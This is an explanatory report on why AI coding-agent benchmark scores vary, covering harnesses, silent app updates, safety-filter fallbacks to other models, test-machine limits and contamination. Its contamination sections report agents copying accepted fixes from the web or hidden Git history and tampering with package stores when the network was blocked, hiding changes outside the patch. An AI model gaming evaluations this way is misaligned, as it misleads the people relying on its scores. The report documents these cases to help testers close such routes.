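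Strong models may depend less on the harness. Opus 5.5 completed 391 tasks from the larger set in all three harnesses, and passed 95.1% of them in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han also tested the older Opus 5 in Claude Code, once without the file-editing tools and once without the command line. Both times, it stayed within one task of its usual result on the hard set. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a similar result from *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compared harnesses on realistic workflows and found that weaker models were more sensitive to the harness.

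The effect of a model setting can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han switched off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by two or three points in the other harnesses, a rise that could be due to chance. So an owner who tests a new effort level in one harness can't assume the same gain in another.

### How much of the variation belongs to the harness

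If researchers run every model in every harness, they can calculate how much of the variation in results each term of the sum explains. Dan and colleagues did this for three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the interaction for 0.4%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between individual attempts.

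The choice of model can still matter even though its share is small, because these shares describe single passes and failures. Most of that variation comes from which task an agent happens to fail on which attempt, and averaging scores over hundreds of tasks removes much of it. Without the task and leftover shares, the model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variation, the interaction for 11% and the harness for 9%.

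Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before calculating the shares, so their figures have no task term. Across five open-weight models and five harnesses, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and reruns for 18%. Excluding reruns, the shares are roughly 71%, 15% and 15%, fairly close to the coding result. But the shares varied by kind of task. On questions about long patient histories, where the harness affects which records the model sees, the harness and the interaction together reached 40%.

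Such shares depend on which systems the researchers include, so adding one very weak model would increase the model's share even if the harnesses stayed the same. The coding scores also left little room for a harness effect, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 passed at least 95% of tasks in every harness. Inkling had more room to vary, and its scores ranged from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode.

The choice of harness can also make little difference on average even when its effect varies widely between models. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and graded the results with rubrics. It ran four of its models in both Claude Code and Codex.

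| Model | Score in Codex | Score in Claude Code | Claude Code's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | +6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | +14.1 |

The four differences average −0.1 points, so neither harness is better overall for these models. But the models' ranking depends on the harness. GLM-5.3-Flash beats Gemini 3.5 Flash by almost 25 points in Claude Code but trails it by nearly five in Codex. None of the four models comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the differences can't come from a harness favoring its own company's models. They may partly reflect how well each harness connects to other companies' models.

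Which app gives better results can also depend on the subject. Seed2.1 Pro did better in Codex on biology and on chemistry and materials, but five points better in Claude Code on physics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they repeated few attempts, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. But in every field, GLM-5.3-Flash did better in Claude Code and Gemini did better in Codex, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the two largest gaps.

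### Similar success at very different cost

Harnesses often differ more in how many tokens they use than in how many tasks they solve. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. But Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many.

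The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, even though a harness normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far with each model call. Liu and Han estimate that mini-SWE-agent's standing instructions alone take about 800 tokens, so Goose's count may leave out much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev themselves list differences in how harnesses count tokens as one possible cause of the gap.

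They also found that the harnesses failed in different ways, with similar patterns for both models. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Harnesses with nearly equal pass rates could therefore cause different problems for users, such as having to check bad code or having to wait.

Liu and Han calculated the cost of each attempt from the tokens it used and the model's list price. Opus 5.5 cost 39 to 42 cents per hard task in all three harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success.

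These differences come from the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends with every step, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens overall, because the model took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step sent the growing conversation again.

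Other studies also found that the difference between harnesses depends on the model. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. In Arjmandi's corrected figures, a solved task with GPT-5.5 cost 1.2 times as much in deepagents as in Codex. With Opus, it cost between 1.3 and 1.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's harness, but some attempts left no record of their usage, so the true order is uncertain.

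An owner who publishes only pass rates would report many of these configurations as tied. Cost per solved task is a useful second column if the owner counts repeated text the same way for every harness.

### Where the 20-point gaps come from

If harnesses usually differ by a few points, the much larger gaps in some studies need explaining. Besides the 21.8-point range for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, Liu and Han cite a 23.8-point spread between six harnesses in *Harness-Bench* and a 27.4-point spread in an early version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026).

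Chance accounts for some of the gap between harnesses. Liu and Han point out that most published comparisons run each configuration only once, and that repeated runs of the same setup can differ by up to six points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among six harnesses will also tend to be larger than the gap between two, even if all six are equally good. But chance can't produce a 20-point gap on a suite of reasonable size.

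A bad connection between the harness and the test suite can lower scores sharply. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in a harness called OpenClaw with two different adapters, the code that links a harness to a suite. With the simple adapter, the model had to write out its changes as a patch, and the grader couldn't apply 69% of the patches, often because a line number or some formatting was wrong. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the testing software produced the patch. The pass rate rose from 19.3% to 71.2% (19.1% and 73.4% in the earlier version that Liu and Han cite). A suite owner who connected one harness well and another badly would see a large gap that had little to do with how either harness performs in normal use.

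A tight limit on how much a model can read at once can have a similar effect. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better handling of the conversation nearly doubled a small model's score when the limit was 20,000 tokens. Arjmandi adds that the same study found almost no effect with a wide limit. The collapse on browser tasks also occurred under a low limit, which Wang and colleagues had set deliberately to make the summaries matter. In the released harnesses, with the models' normal limits, summarizing happened in only 2% to 5% of attempts.

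A model's training also affects how well it works with a given harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on recordings of one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Before that training, the models' scores varied far less between harnesses. Gorinova and colleagues suggest that commercial models may also work better with some harnesses because of the tools they used in training.

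Results in public tables also depend on the choices of whoever submits each entry. The companies behind the Opus 4.6 entries each set up their own system, and may have used different effort levels or spent more time preparing for Terminal-Bench. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats similar differences in the Terminal-Bench table as observational. It notes that GPT-5's score ranges from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex. These figures show that the whole setup can matter a great deal, but they don't show how much of the difference would remain if one person ran both harnesses with the same settings.

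These explanations don't account for every large gap. In the current version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues gave seven harnesses the same type of adapter and averaged three runs of 350 tasks for each configuration. With Qwen 3.6-flash, Hermes still scored highest at 62.8% and GenericAgent lowest at 38.5%. The 24.3-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on the weakest harness in the group. Without GenericAgent and a modified version of it, the range falls to 10.3 points for Qwen, 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 4.4 for GLM 5.1. GenericAgent was also much cheaper, at $39 for all 350 tasks with Qwen compared with $104 for Hermes. So a buyer choosing between established harnesses for a strong model will probably see a difference of a few points, but a cheap harness with a weaker model could do much worse.

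### A shared harness or each app as sold

The best argument for a shared harness is that the tester deliberately changes only the model. This suits someone who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one, or who plans to build a product on several companies' models. A shared harness is also likely to rank models correctly when the differences between them are large. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness, but by only 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model.

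A shared harness can still favor one model over another. A developer who tested GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash only in Claude Code would reach the opposite conclusion from one who used only Codex, even though each used the same harness for both models. A minimal harness doesn't solve this, because some models may need the planning, summaries or extra tools that it leaves out.

Testing each app as sold avoids that problem by measuring what customers use. For this reason, Gorinova and colleagues argue that a benchmark should score the whole system. The result also includes any benefit from a company designing its model and harness together, and can include what the agent costs and whether it finishes on time.

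The evidence that models do best in their makers' own software is mixed. *Harness-Bench* cites a study in which proprietary models did, and GPT-5's Terminal-Bench results fit that pattern. But Claude Code had the lowest of the nine Opus 4.6 scores, and on *Claw-SWE-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 76.5% in DeepSeek's own harness and 81.7% in Hermes. Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 had a two-point lead in Claude Code. Their result is probably a better guide to what a top model gains from its maker's harness, because they ran all the harnesses themselves on the same tasks.

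The main drawback of testing apps is that nobody can tell whether the model or the software around it caused the result. The same problem arises when a table mixes the two approaches. In the main results of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scores 93.2% in Claude Code, and its Haiku 5.5 scores 87.2% in mini-SWE-agent at a lower effort level. Dan and colleagues label the harness and effort level in every row, so readers can see that the conditions differ, but they can't tell how much of the six-point gap comes from the models.

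An owner who has the resources should follow Arjmandi's design and run each model both in its maker's harness and in a shared one. With two models and one rerun of each combination, that takes eight runs instead of the two in a simple comparison. If the same model leads in both setups, the result is less likely to depend on one harness. If the lead changes, the owner should publish both results, because their average describes neither product. Gorinova and colleagues propose a less demanding minimum for public benchmarks, which is to state the versions of the harness, the test environment and the tasks, and to include at least one comparison that changes something other than the model.

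If the owner can afford to test with only one harness, it should be the one the decision is about. A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex subscriptions should test those apps with the settings its engineers will use. A company building its own agent should test each model in that agent, even if it is unfinished, because a model's success in someone else's harness may not carry over.

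## Changes in the app that leave the model's name the same

An app's maker can change the default effort level, the system prompt or the safety filters without changing the model name in the menu. Even if a company tests the exact app its engineers use, its score can therefore describe a version they no longer have. Two people who both tested "Opus 4.6" may have tested different systems, or the same app before and after an update.

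### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made to the software around its models.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users could still choose high, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

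A March 26 update to Claude Code introduced a bug. The app normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that its reasons for an edit remain available. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the update deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

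On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a system prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

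The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the brevity instruction also affected Opus 4.7. All three changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and the Claude Cowork app, but not the API. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings would have measured a different system depending on the date.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort for Opus 4.6 | Other problem |
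|---|---|---|
| Until March 3 | High | None of the three |
| March 4 to 25 | Medium | None |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium | Lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| April 7 to 9 | High | Lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| April 10 to 15 | High | None |
| April 16 to 19 | High | Brevity instruction |
| From April 20 | High | None |

Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's daily use reproduced the problems at first. Many employees used a test build instead of the public one, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. An ordinary coding suite would probably have missed it too, because suites usually start each task in a new session and never leave it idle for an hour. Real users do leave sessions idle that long. Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them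 than in recent ones.

The brevity instruction would also have been hard to detect with a small suite. On 40 tasks, a 3% drop is about one task, and a rerun could easily change the score by that much. Scores may not show that an app has changed, so testers have to record its version.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT on January 10, 2026, and mistakenly shortened a third, Extended. It restored Extended on February 4. A test at that setting in late January therefore gave the model less time to reason than the same test in mid-February. Testing through the API doesn't avoid every such change. On May 28, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API to produce fewer long or bullet-heavy replies, and kept the name. A publisher comparing drafts from before and after that date would have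 been comparing two versions of the model.

### When another model answers

Sometimes a different model writes the answer. For example, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Claude Fable 5's safety filters had flagged. This fallback was optional in the API.

The testing firm Vals AI switched it on. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the model 93.18% on the science test GPQA Diamond. The firm also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this lowered Fable's GPQA score to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

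If both scores come from the same attempts, Fable was right on between about 89% and 100% of the questions it answered itself. Fable correctly answered 55.56% of all the questions and Opus correctly answered another 37.62%, so one model or the other got the remaining 6.82% wrong. If Fable made all those mistakes, it answered 62.38% of the questions and got 89% of those right (55.56 ÷ 62.38). The 100% figure assumes Opus made them all.

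The 93.18% score applies to someone who asks science questions in the Claude app, because the app switches models automatically, but Opus supplied about 40% of the correct answers. The 55.56% score applies to someone whose program calls the API without a fallback, because the program gets no answer after a refusal. Neither score measures Fable's science knowledge. The range of 89% to 100% comes closer, but it covers only the questions that the filters let through, which probably include little biology.

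Those questions may also have been easier for other models, so a fair comparison has to score every model on the same ones. Agents' Last Exam did this for the tasks that Fable completed alone in Claude Code. Fable passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 15.8%.

An average over many subjects can hide the effect of refusals. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a blended score for Fable 5 and recorded a fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. Anthropic had reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Tasks and sessions are different units, but a suite with many science questions will probably trigger the filters more often than ordinary use does.

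Filters can affect coding scores as well. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 23 of 267 attempts involved a fallback, and counting them as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, which means 16 of the 23 had passed. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 attempts involved a fallback, and the score falls from 22.90% to 10.69%. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 attempts it made alone (42%), while 32 of the other 195 passed (16%). The flagged tasks may have been harder, or the Opus models may be worse at them. Either way, an Opus model took part in most of the attempts behind the 22.90% score.

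#### One model name with different filters

Anthropic has changed the filters several times while keeping the model names. After access to Fable 5 was interrupted in June 2026, the company released it again with an additional cybersecurity filter. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, tested both releases. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on Mercor's software engineering suite fell by about ten points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involved finding faults in a running system from its logs and measurements, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On professional services tasks, the two releases scored 43.6% and 43.3%. Mercor attributes the drop in software engineering to the new filter, which it says flagged harmless debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. The scores fit that explanation, although Mercor doesn't report how many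 attempts Opus took over.

The same model can also have different filters on different hosts. Anthropic updated its biology filter in its own apps and API on August 6, and the versions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host were due to follow. Until they did, two testers using the same model through different hosts on the same day could have received different numbers of refusals.

#### Fallbacks in current models

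Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Opus 5 takes flagged requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced language models, while Opus 4.8 takes those about offensive cybersecurity. The apps, including Claude Code, switch models automatically unless the user turns this off, and the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. API users still have to set up the fallback themselves. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an ordinary bug fix could trigger a switch if the codebase contains security tests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that conversations with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can also switch models automatically.

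Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a refusal as a normal response, with the reason in a separate field. A program that checks only for errors would therefore grade the empty answer as wrong. Anthropic also blocks requests for a model's internal reasoning and recommends no fallback for them. One of its examples of a prompt that can cause such a refusal asks for a "reasoning" field in a structured reply, which a suite owner might well request from a model that grades with a rubric.

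OpenAI has used fallbacks too. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, Codex sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, and its logs showed which model responded. For the models OpenAI now considers most capable at cyberattacks, *Cybersecurity checks* describes API errors and temporary limits on API access, and warns that Codex has different safeguards.

ChatGPT can also switch models when a user reaches a limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continue with GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. Someone who pastes 40 writing tasks into ChatGPT by hand could start the suite on one model and finish it on another.

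The same menu name can refer to different models. In November 2026, "GPT-6" in ChatGPT meant GPT-6 Sol at the levels from Instant to Extra High, but GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. "Latest" meant GPT-6.2 in the new menu and GPT-6 in the old one.

### Chat app, coding app and API

With the same model, two products may still use different effort levels by default. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives that model's default as extra-high, while Anthropic (2026) set the default for Opus 4.8 to high. Anyone who compared the two in Claude Code without changing the settings gave the older model more reasoning. According to claudefa.st, an independent guide, both models default to high in the API, so the same comparison there would have been fairer. (Unequal effort levels also complicate Every's Senior Engineer Benchmark.)

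The same setting may select different models for different accounts. Claude Code has a setting called "best", which Anthropic defines as Fable for users who have access to it and Opus for everyone else.

The tone of a chat app's answers also depends on the maker's system prompt and any preferences the user adds. OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make the model more conversational, and it lets users adjust the model's warmth and use of emoji. If one person has set ChatGPT to be terse and a colleague has kept the default settings, they will judge different drafts.

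Microsoft (2026) points out that a coding app's harness may include the working directory and operating system in the system prompt. A folder named "benchmark-task-7" could then reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Chat apps may also give the model notes from past conversations or results from the web. If an editor developed an article with the app last month and now uses that article as a test, the app's memory may contain part of the answer. To compare models, a tester should switch off both features and start a new conversation for each task. Leaving them on may be better for testing how the app performs in daily use, but a colleague's account may then give different results.

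API users can reduce this uncertainty by requesting a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that often has a date in its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* says that snapshots keep performance and behavior consistent. But the only snapshot it lists has the same undated name as the model, so if OpenAI later updates the model, a tester's record of that name won't show which version was tested. Using a snapshot also doesn't keep the harness or the tester's own settings constant.

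### The host and the test machine

Many companies host the same open-weight model. Some save memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely (quantization), which can change the answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the choice of host among the settings that make two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that this choice caused the largest variation in Epoch's results.

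The computer on which an agent runs its programs can also affect the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six settings for computing resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, February 2026). The score was six percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the suite's recommended resources.

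Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks with machine errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the agents that had crashed weren't close to a solution. With still more resources, machine errors fell by only 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four points because agents were succeeding with methods that need a lot of memory.

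In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data science packages, which uses up all the memory a tight limit allows before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics using only Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A tight memory limit could therefore change which model ranks first.

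The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being skeptical of leads under three points until the tester has documented and matched the setups. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the API slows down when it is busy, but it hasn't measured this. A slow API would matter most in a suite with a strict time limit, such as Arjmandi's 20 minutes.

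### Checking which model answered

Before each stage of testing, Arjmandi used a program to check that the right models were answering. The program sent a request and compared the model name in the response with the name in the study's plan. When it requested "gpt-5.5", the response gave the name "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", which the program correctly accepted as a dated version of the same model.

The program also asked the models when their training data ended. DeepSeek's model gave three different dates, from July 2023 to July 2024, so Arjmandi treated such answers as advisory only. Asking a chat app which model it is running may be no more reliable.

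Arjmandi reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts, and kept to one host for the whole study so that the level of quantization wouldn't change between runs. But the first version of the check used OpenRouter's default route, so it could have approved a copy of the model that the study never used. Arjmandi changed the check to send its request to the same host as the tests.

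A model with fallbacks may be replaced by a substitute halfway through a task, so the tester has to check the model name in every response as well as checking before the run. After a switch, Anthropic's API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those responses include the substitute's name but not the usual marker of a switch. In Claude Code, evaluators of Fable 5 had to search a separate log to find the switches.

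Checking the model's name would not have caught the Claude Code problems, because the right model was answering all along. As a second safeguard, Arjmandi's software turned the settings of each configuration into a short code and saved it with every attempt, so a changed setting would produce a different code. This works only for settings that the tester can see, which is why the version of the harness matters too. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) warns that harnesses sometimes change several times a day. Testers should turn off automatic updates during a run if they can. They should also alternate between models instead of testing them on different days, so that a change they can't see is likely to affect both.

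### What to record

Labs also change their own test settings between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* lists how Anthropic tested its models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 489 of the 500 tasks and had a planning tool. Claude 4 attempted all 500 without the planning tool and with reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic turned reasoning on and averaged the results of 25 trials. The rise in scores between these models therefore partly reflects changes in the test, and readers can tell only because Anthropic disclosed the settings.

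The owner of a private suite should save at least the following with each result.

| Setting | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Time | Date and time of every attempt |
| Product | Chat app, coding app or API, and the subscription plan |
| Model | The name requested, any dated snapshot, and the name in each response |
| Effort | The actual level, even if it was the default |
| Harness | Version number, tools, and limits on turns or cost |
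| Instructions | System prompt, style settings and any instruction files in the project |
| Other information | Whether memory, web search and connected files were on |
| Safety filters | Fallback models, number of refusals and switches, and how each counted in the score |
| Host | The company that ran the model, and the quantization if known |
| Test machine | Guaranteed memory, the limit at which a task stops, processor, time limit and number of tasks running at once |
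| Suite | Version, number of tasks and attempts, and version of the grader |

A chat app won't show all of its settings. Its full system prompt may be secret, and its maker may not publish a version number. The tester should record any hidden settings as "unknown", save the complete answers, and avoid combining attempts from different weeks into one score.

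## How a private suite becomes contaminated

A test is contaminated if the model has seen its tasks or answers, or can look them up. Contamination can raise a model's score without making the model more useful. Even complete records of a test don't show whether the model had seen the tasks before.

The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from public Python projects. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the suite, and advised other labs to do the same.

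### Answers that models remembered

OpenAI first became suspicious of its GPT-5.2 after the model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes.

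OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, reference solution and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. One model judged how much new information each reply contained. Another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

All three models reproduced parts of tasks or solutions, but the published examples vary in strength as evidence of contamination. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned details of the task description and the exact fix, a small change to a pattern that checks usernames. GPT-5.2's example is weaker, because the question named the fault (a database query when the username is missing) and a good programmer might guess the two-line fix. Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix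 deleted those lines, so Opus could have learned them from the older code alone.

The suite's faulty tests increase the advantage of remembering the original fix, because they check for function names and unrequested features that appear in it. A model that solved everything except the 82 or so faulty tasks would score about 84%. In Liu and Han's offline runs, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed about 93% of the 492 usable tasks, so it must have passed at least 40 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered what the tests required or inferred it from the surrounding code.

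OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a temporary replacement. Similar questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But Dan and colleagues cite a later audit in which OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI's longer-term answer is to invest in tasks that experts write privately.

### How private tasks get out

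A private suite's answers can still be public. FrontierCode's tasks come from open-source projects, so those projects' accepted changes are online even though Cognition hides its prompts and grading criteria. Most of its reference solutions differ from the accepted changes, which gives some protection. For example, if a project's fix missed an unusual case, and handling that case is a blocking criterion, a model that copies the fix will score zero.

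The publisher Every tests models by asking them to write a missing passage from one of its essays. If the full essay is on Every's website, a model may have been trained on the original passage. Code that was never public is safer, but it can still end up in training data, as Cursor found when a copy of its codebase got into Grok 4.5's.

Running the test also sends the tasks to other companies. The model's provider receives the prompt, every file the agent opens, and the agent's attempts at a solution. Any service that forwards the requests may receive the same material. Arjmandi's study sent tasks to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to DeepInfra through OpenRouter, so five companies handled at least some of them.

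The terms for the product and account the owner used determine whether the provider may keep this material or train on it. A provider that promises not to train on requests may still store them, so the owner should check the terms for both before the first run and save a dated copy, because they may change. The terms state only what the provider has agreed to do, so they are weaker evidence that a task stayed private than never having sent it.

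Grading can expose more of a private suite than running the agent does. Hidden tests can run on the owner's machine after the agent has finished, so the provider never sees them. But an owner who uses a commercial model to compare submissions with the reference solution sends that solution to a lab, whose own models may be in the test. Using an open-weight model on the owner's computer as the judge avoids this.

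Some owners work directly with the labs, as Cognition did when it tested their unreleased models on Junior Dev. To do so, it almost certainly had to send its tasks to the labs' servers. According to The Information, the weaknesses Cognition reported back could include trouble with questions about long stretches of text or code. A lab can respond by training on similar material of its own. That may improve the model on such questions in general, or only on the kind in Junior Dev, and a higher Junior Dev score wouldn't show which.

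### Answers found during the test

An agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that wouldn't be available in the situation the test imitates. Downloading the accepted fix counts, because a new bug doesn't have one yet, but reading a library's manual doesn't, because a programmer with a new bug could do that too.

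When Liu and Han gave DeepSeek and Qwen models web access in early runs, the models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor had an AI agent read the records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it found the fix in the project's own history. Git, which stores this history, keeps later commits as well as earlier ones. If an owner rewinds the bookshop's code to the day before the fix, the fix may remain in a hidden folder, where a single command will display it.

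The software on the test machine can also reveal that a bug has been fixed. In a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already installed. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then reran the tests with the later history removed and internet access restricted. These are the results for four configurations on another public suite, SWE-bench Multilingual.

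| Configuration | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Extra High | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6, Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 leads the older Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with open access but by six with restricted access, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on the open environment. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, drops from second of the four models to last when access is restricted.

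Copying inflates a score by less than its frequency suggests. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, which account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. But restrictions on copying lowered the score by only 14 points, to 73.0%, so Opus could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without copying. Dan and colleagues found a similar proportion in a model that copied GitHub solutions on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

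#### Closing off the answers

Cursor removes the history by deleting the project's Git folder before the agent starts and replacing it with a new one that contains a single commit. It restores the original folder for grading.

Restricting the internet is harder. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking five GitHub addresses, and warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test. A short block list leaves every other site open, and one agent in Cursor's runs found a copy of SWE-bench elsewhere, with hidden tests and reference solutions. Cursor instead allows access only to a list of sites that distribute software packages, but an agent repairing an open-source library might still download a later release that includes the fix.

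Dan and colleagues let the test machine connect only to the model. They also turn off web search tools that run on someone else's servers, because blocking the test machine's connections wouldn't stop those. The owner then has to install in advance everything the agent might need. Liu and Han had to preinstall a search program that OpenCode normally downloads on first use. They also dropped eight tasks that couldn't be checked without a public web service.

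When network access was blocked, some agents tampered with their environment. Dan and colleagues caught agents editing stored copies of software packages or setting up a local source of fake ones. Neither change appears in the submitted patch. The team now grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, so changes made outside the patch don't count.

An owner can also allow internet access and check for misuse afterwards. According to Epoch AI, FrontierCode 1.1 does this and gives zero to attempts that used the web unfairly. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a transcript of every passing attempt and gives no credit for solutions found online. This approach keeps the test closer to everyday work, but it depends on the reviewer noticing the lookup. A closed network is better when the fix is public and the score is meant to measure problem solving. Web access does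 less harm when the task involves a company's unpublished code, provided the later commits have been removed.

The amount of copying in one test is a poor guide to the amount in another. In Dan and colleagues' study, only 32 of Opus 5's 642 attempts with the network open contacted sites that host code. Jain reports that the model tried to cheat more often when it was prompted to keep working without stopping.

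### Tuning a product on its own test

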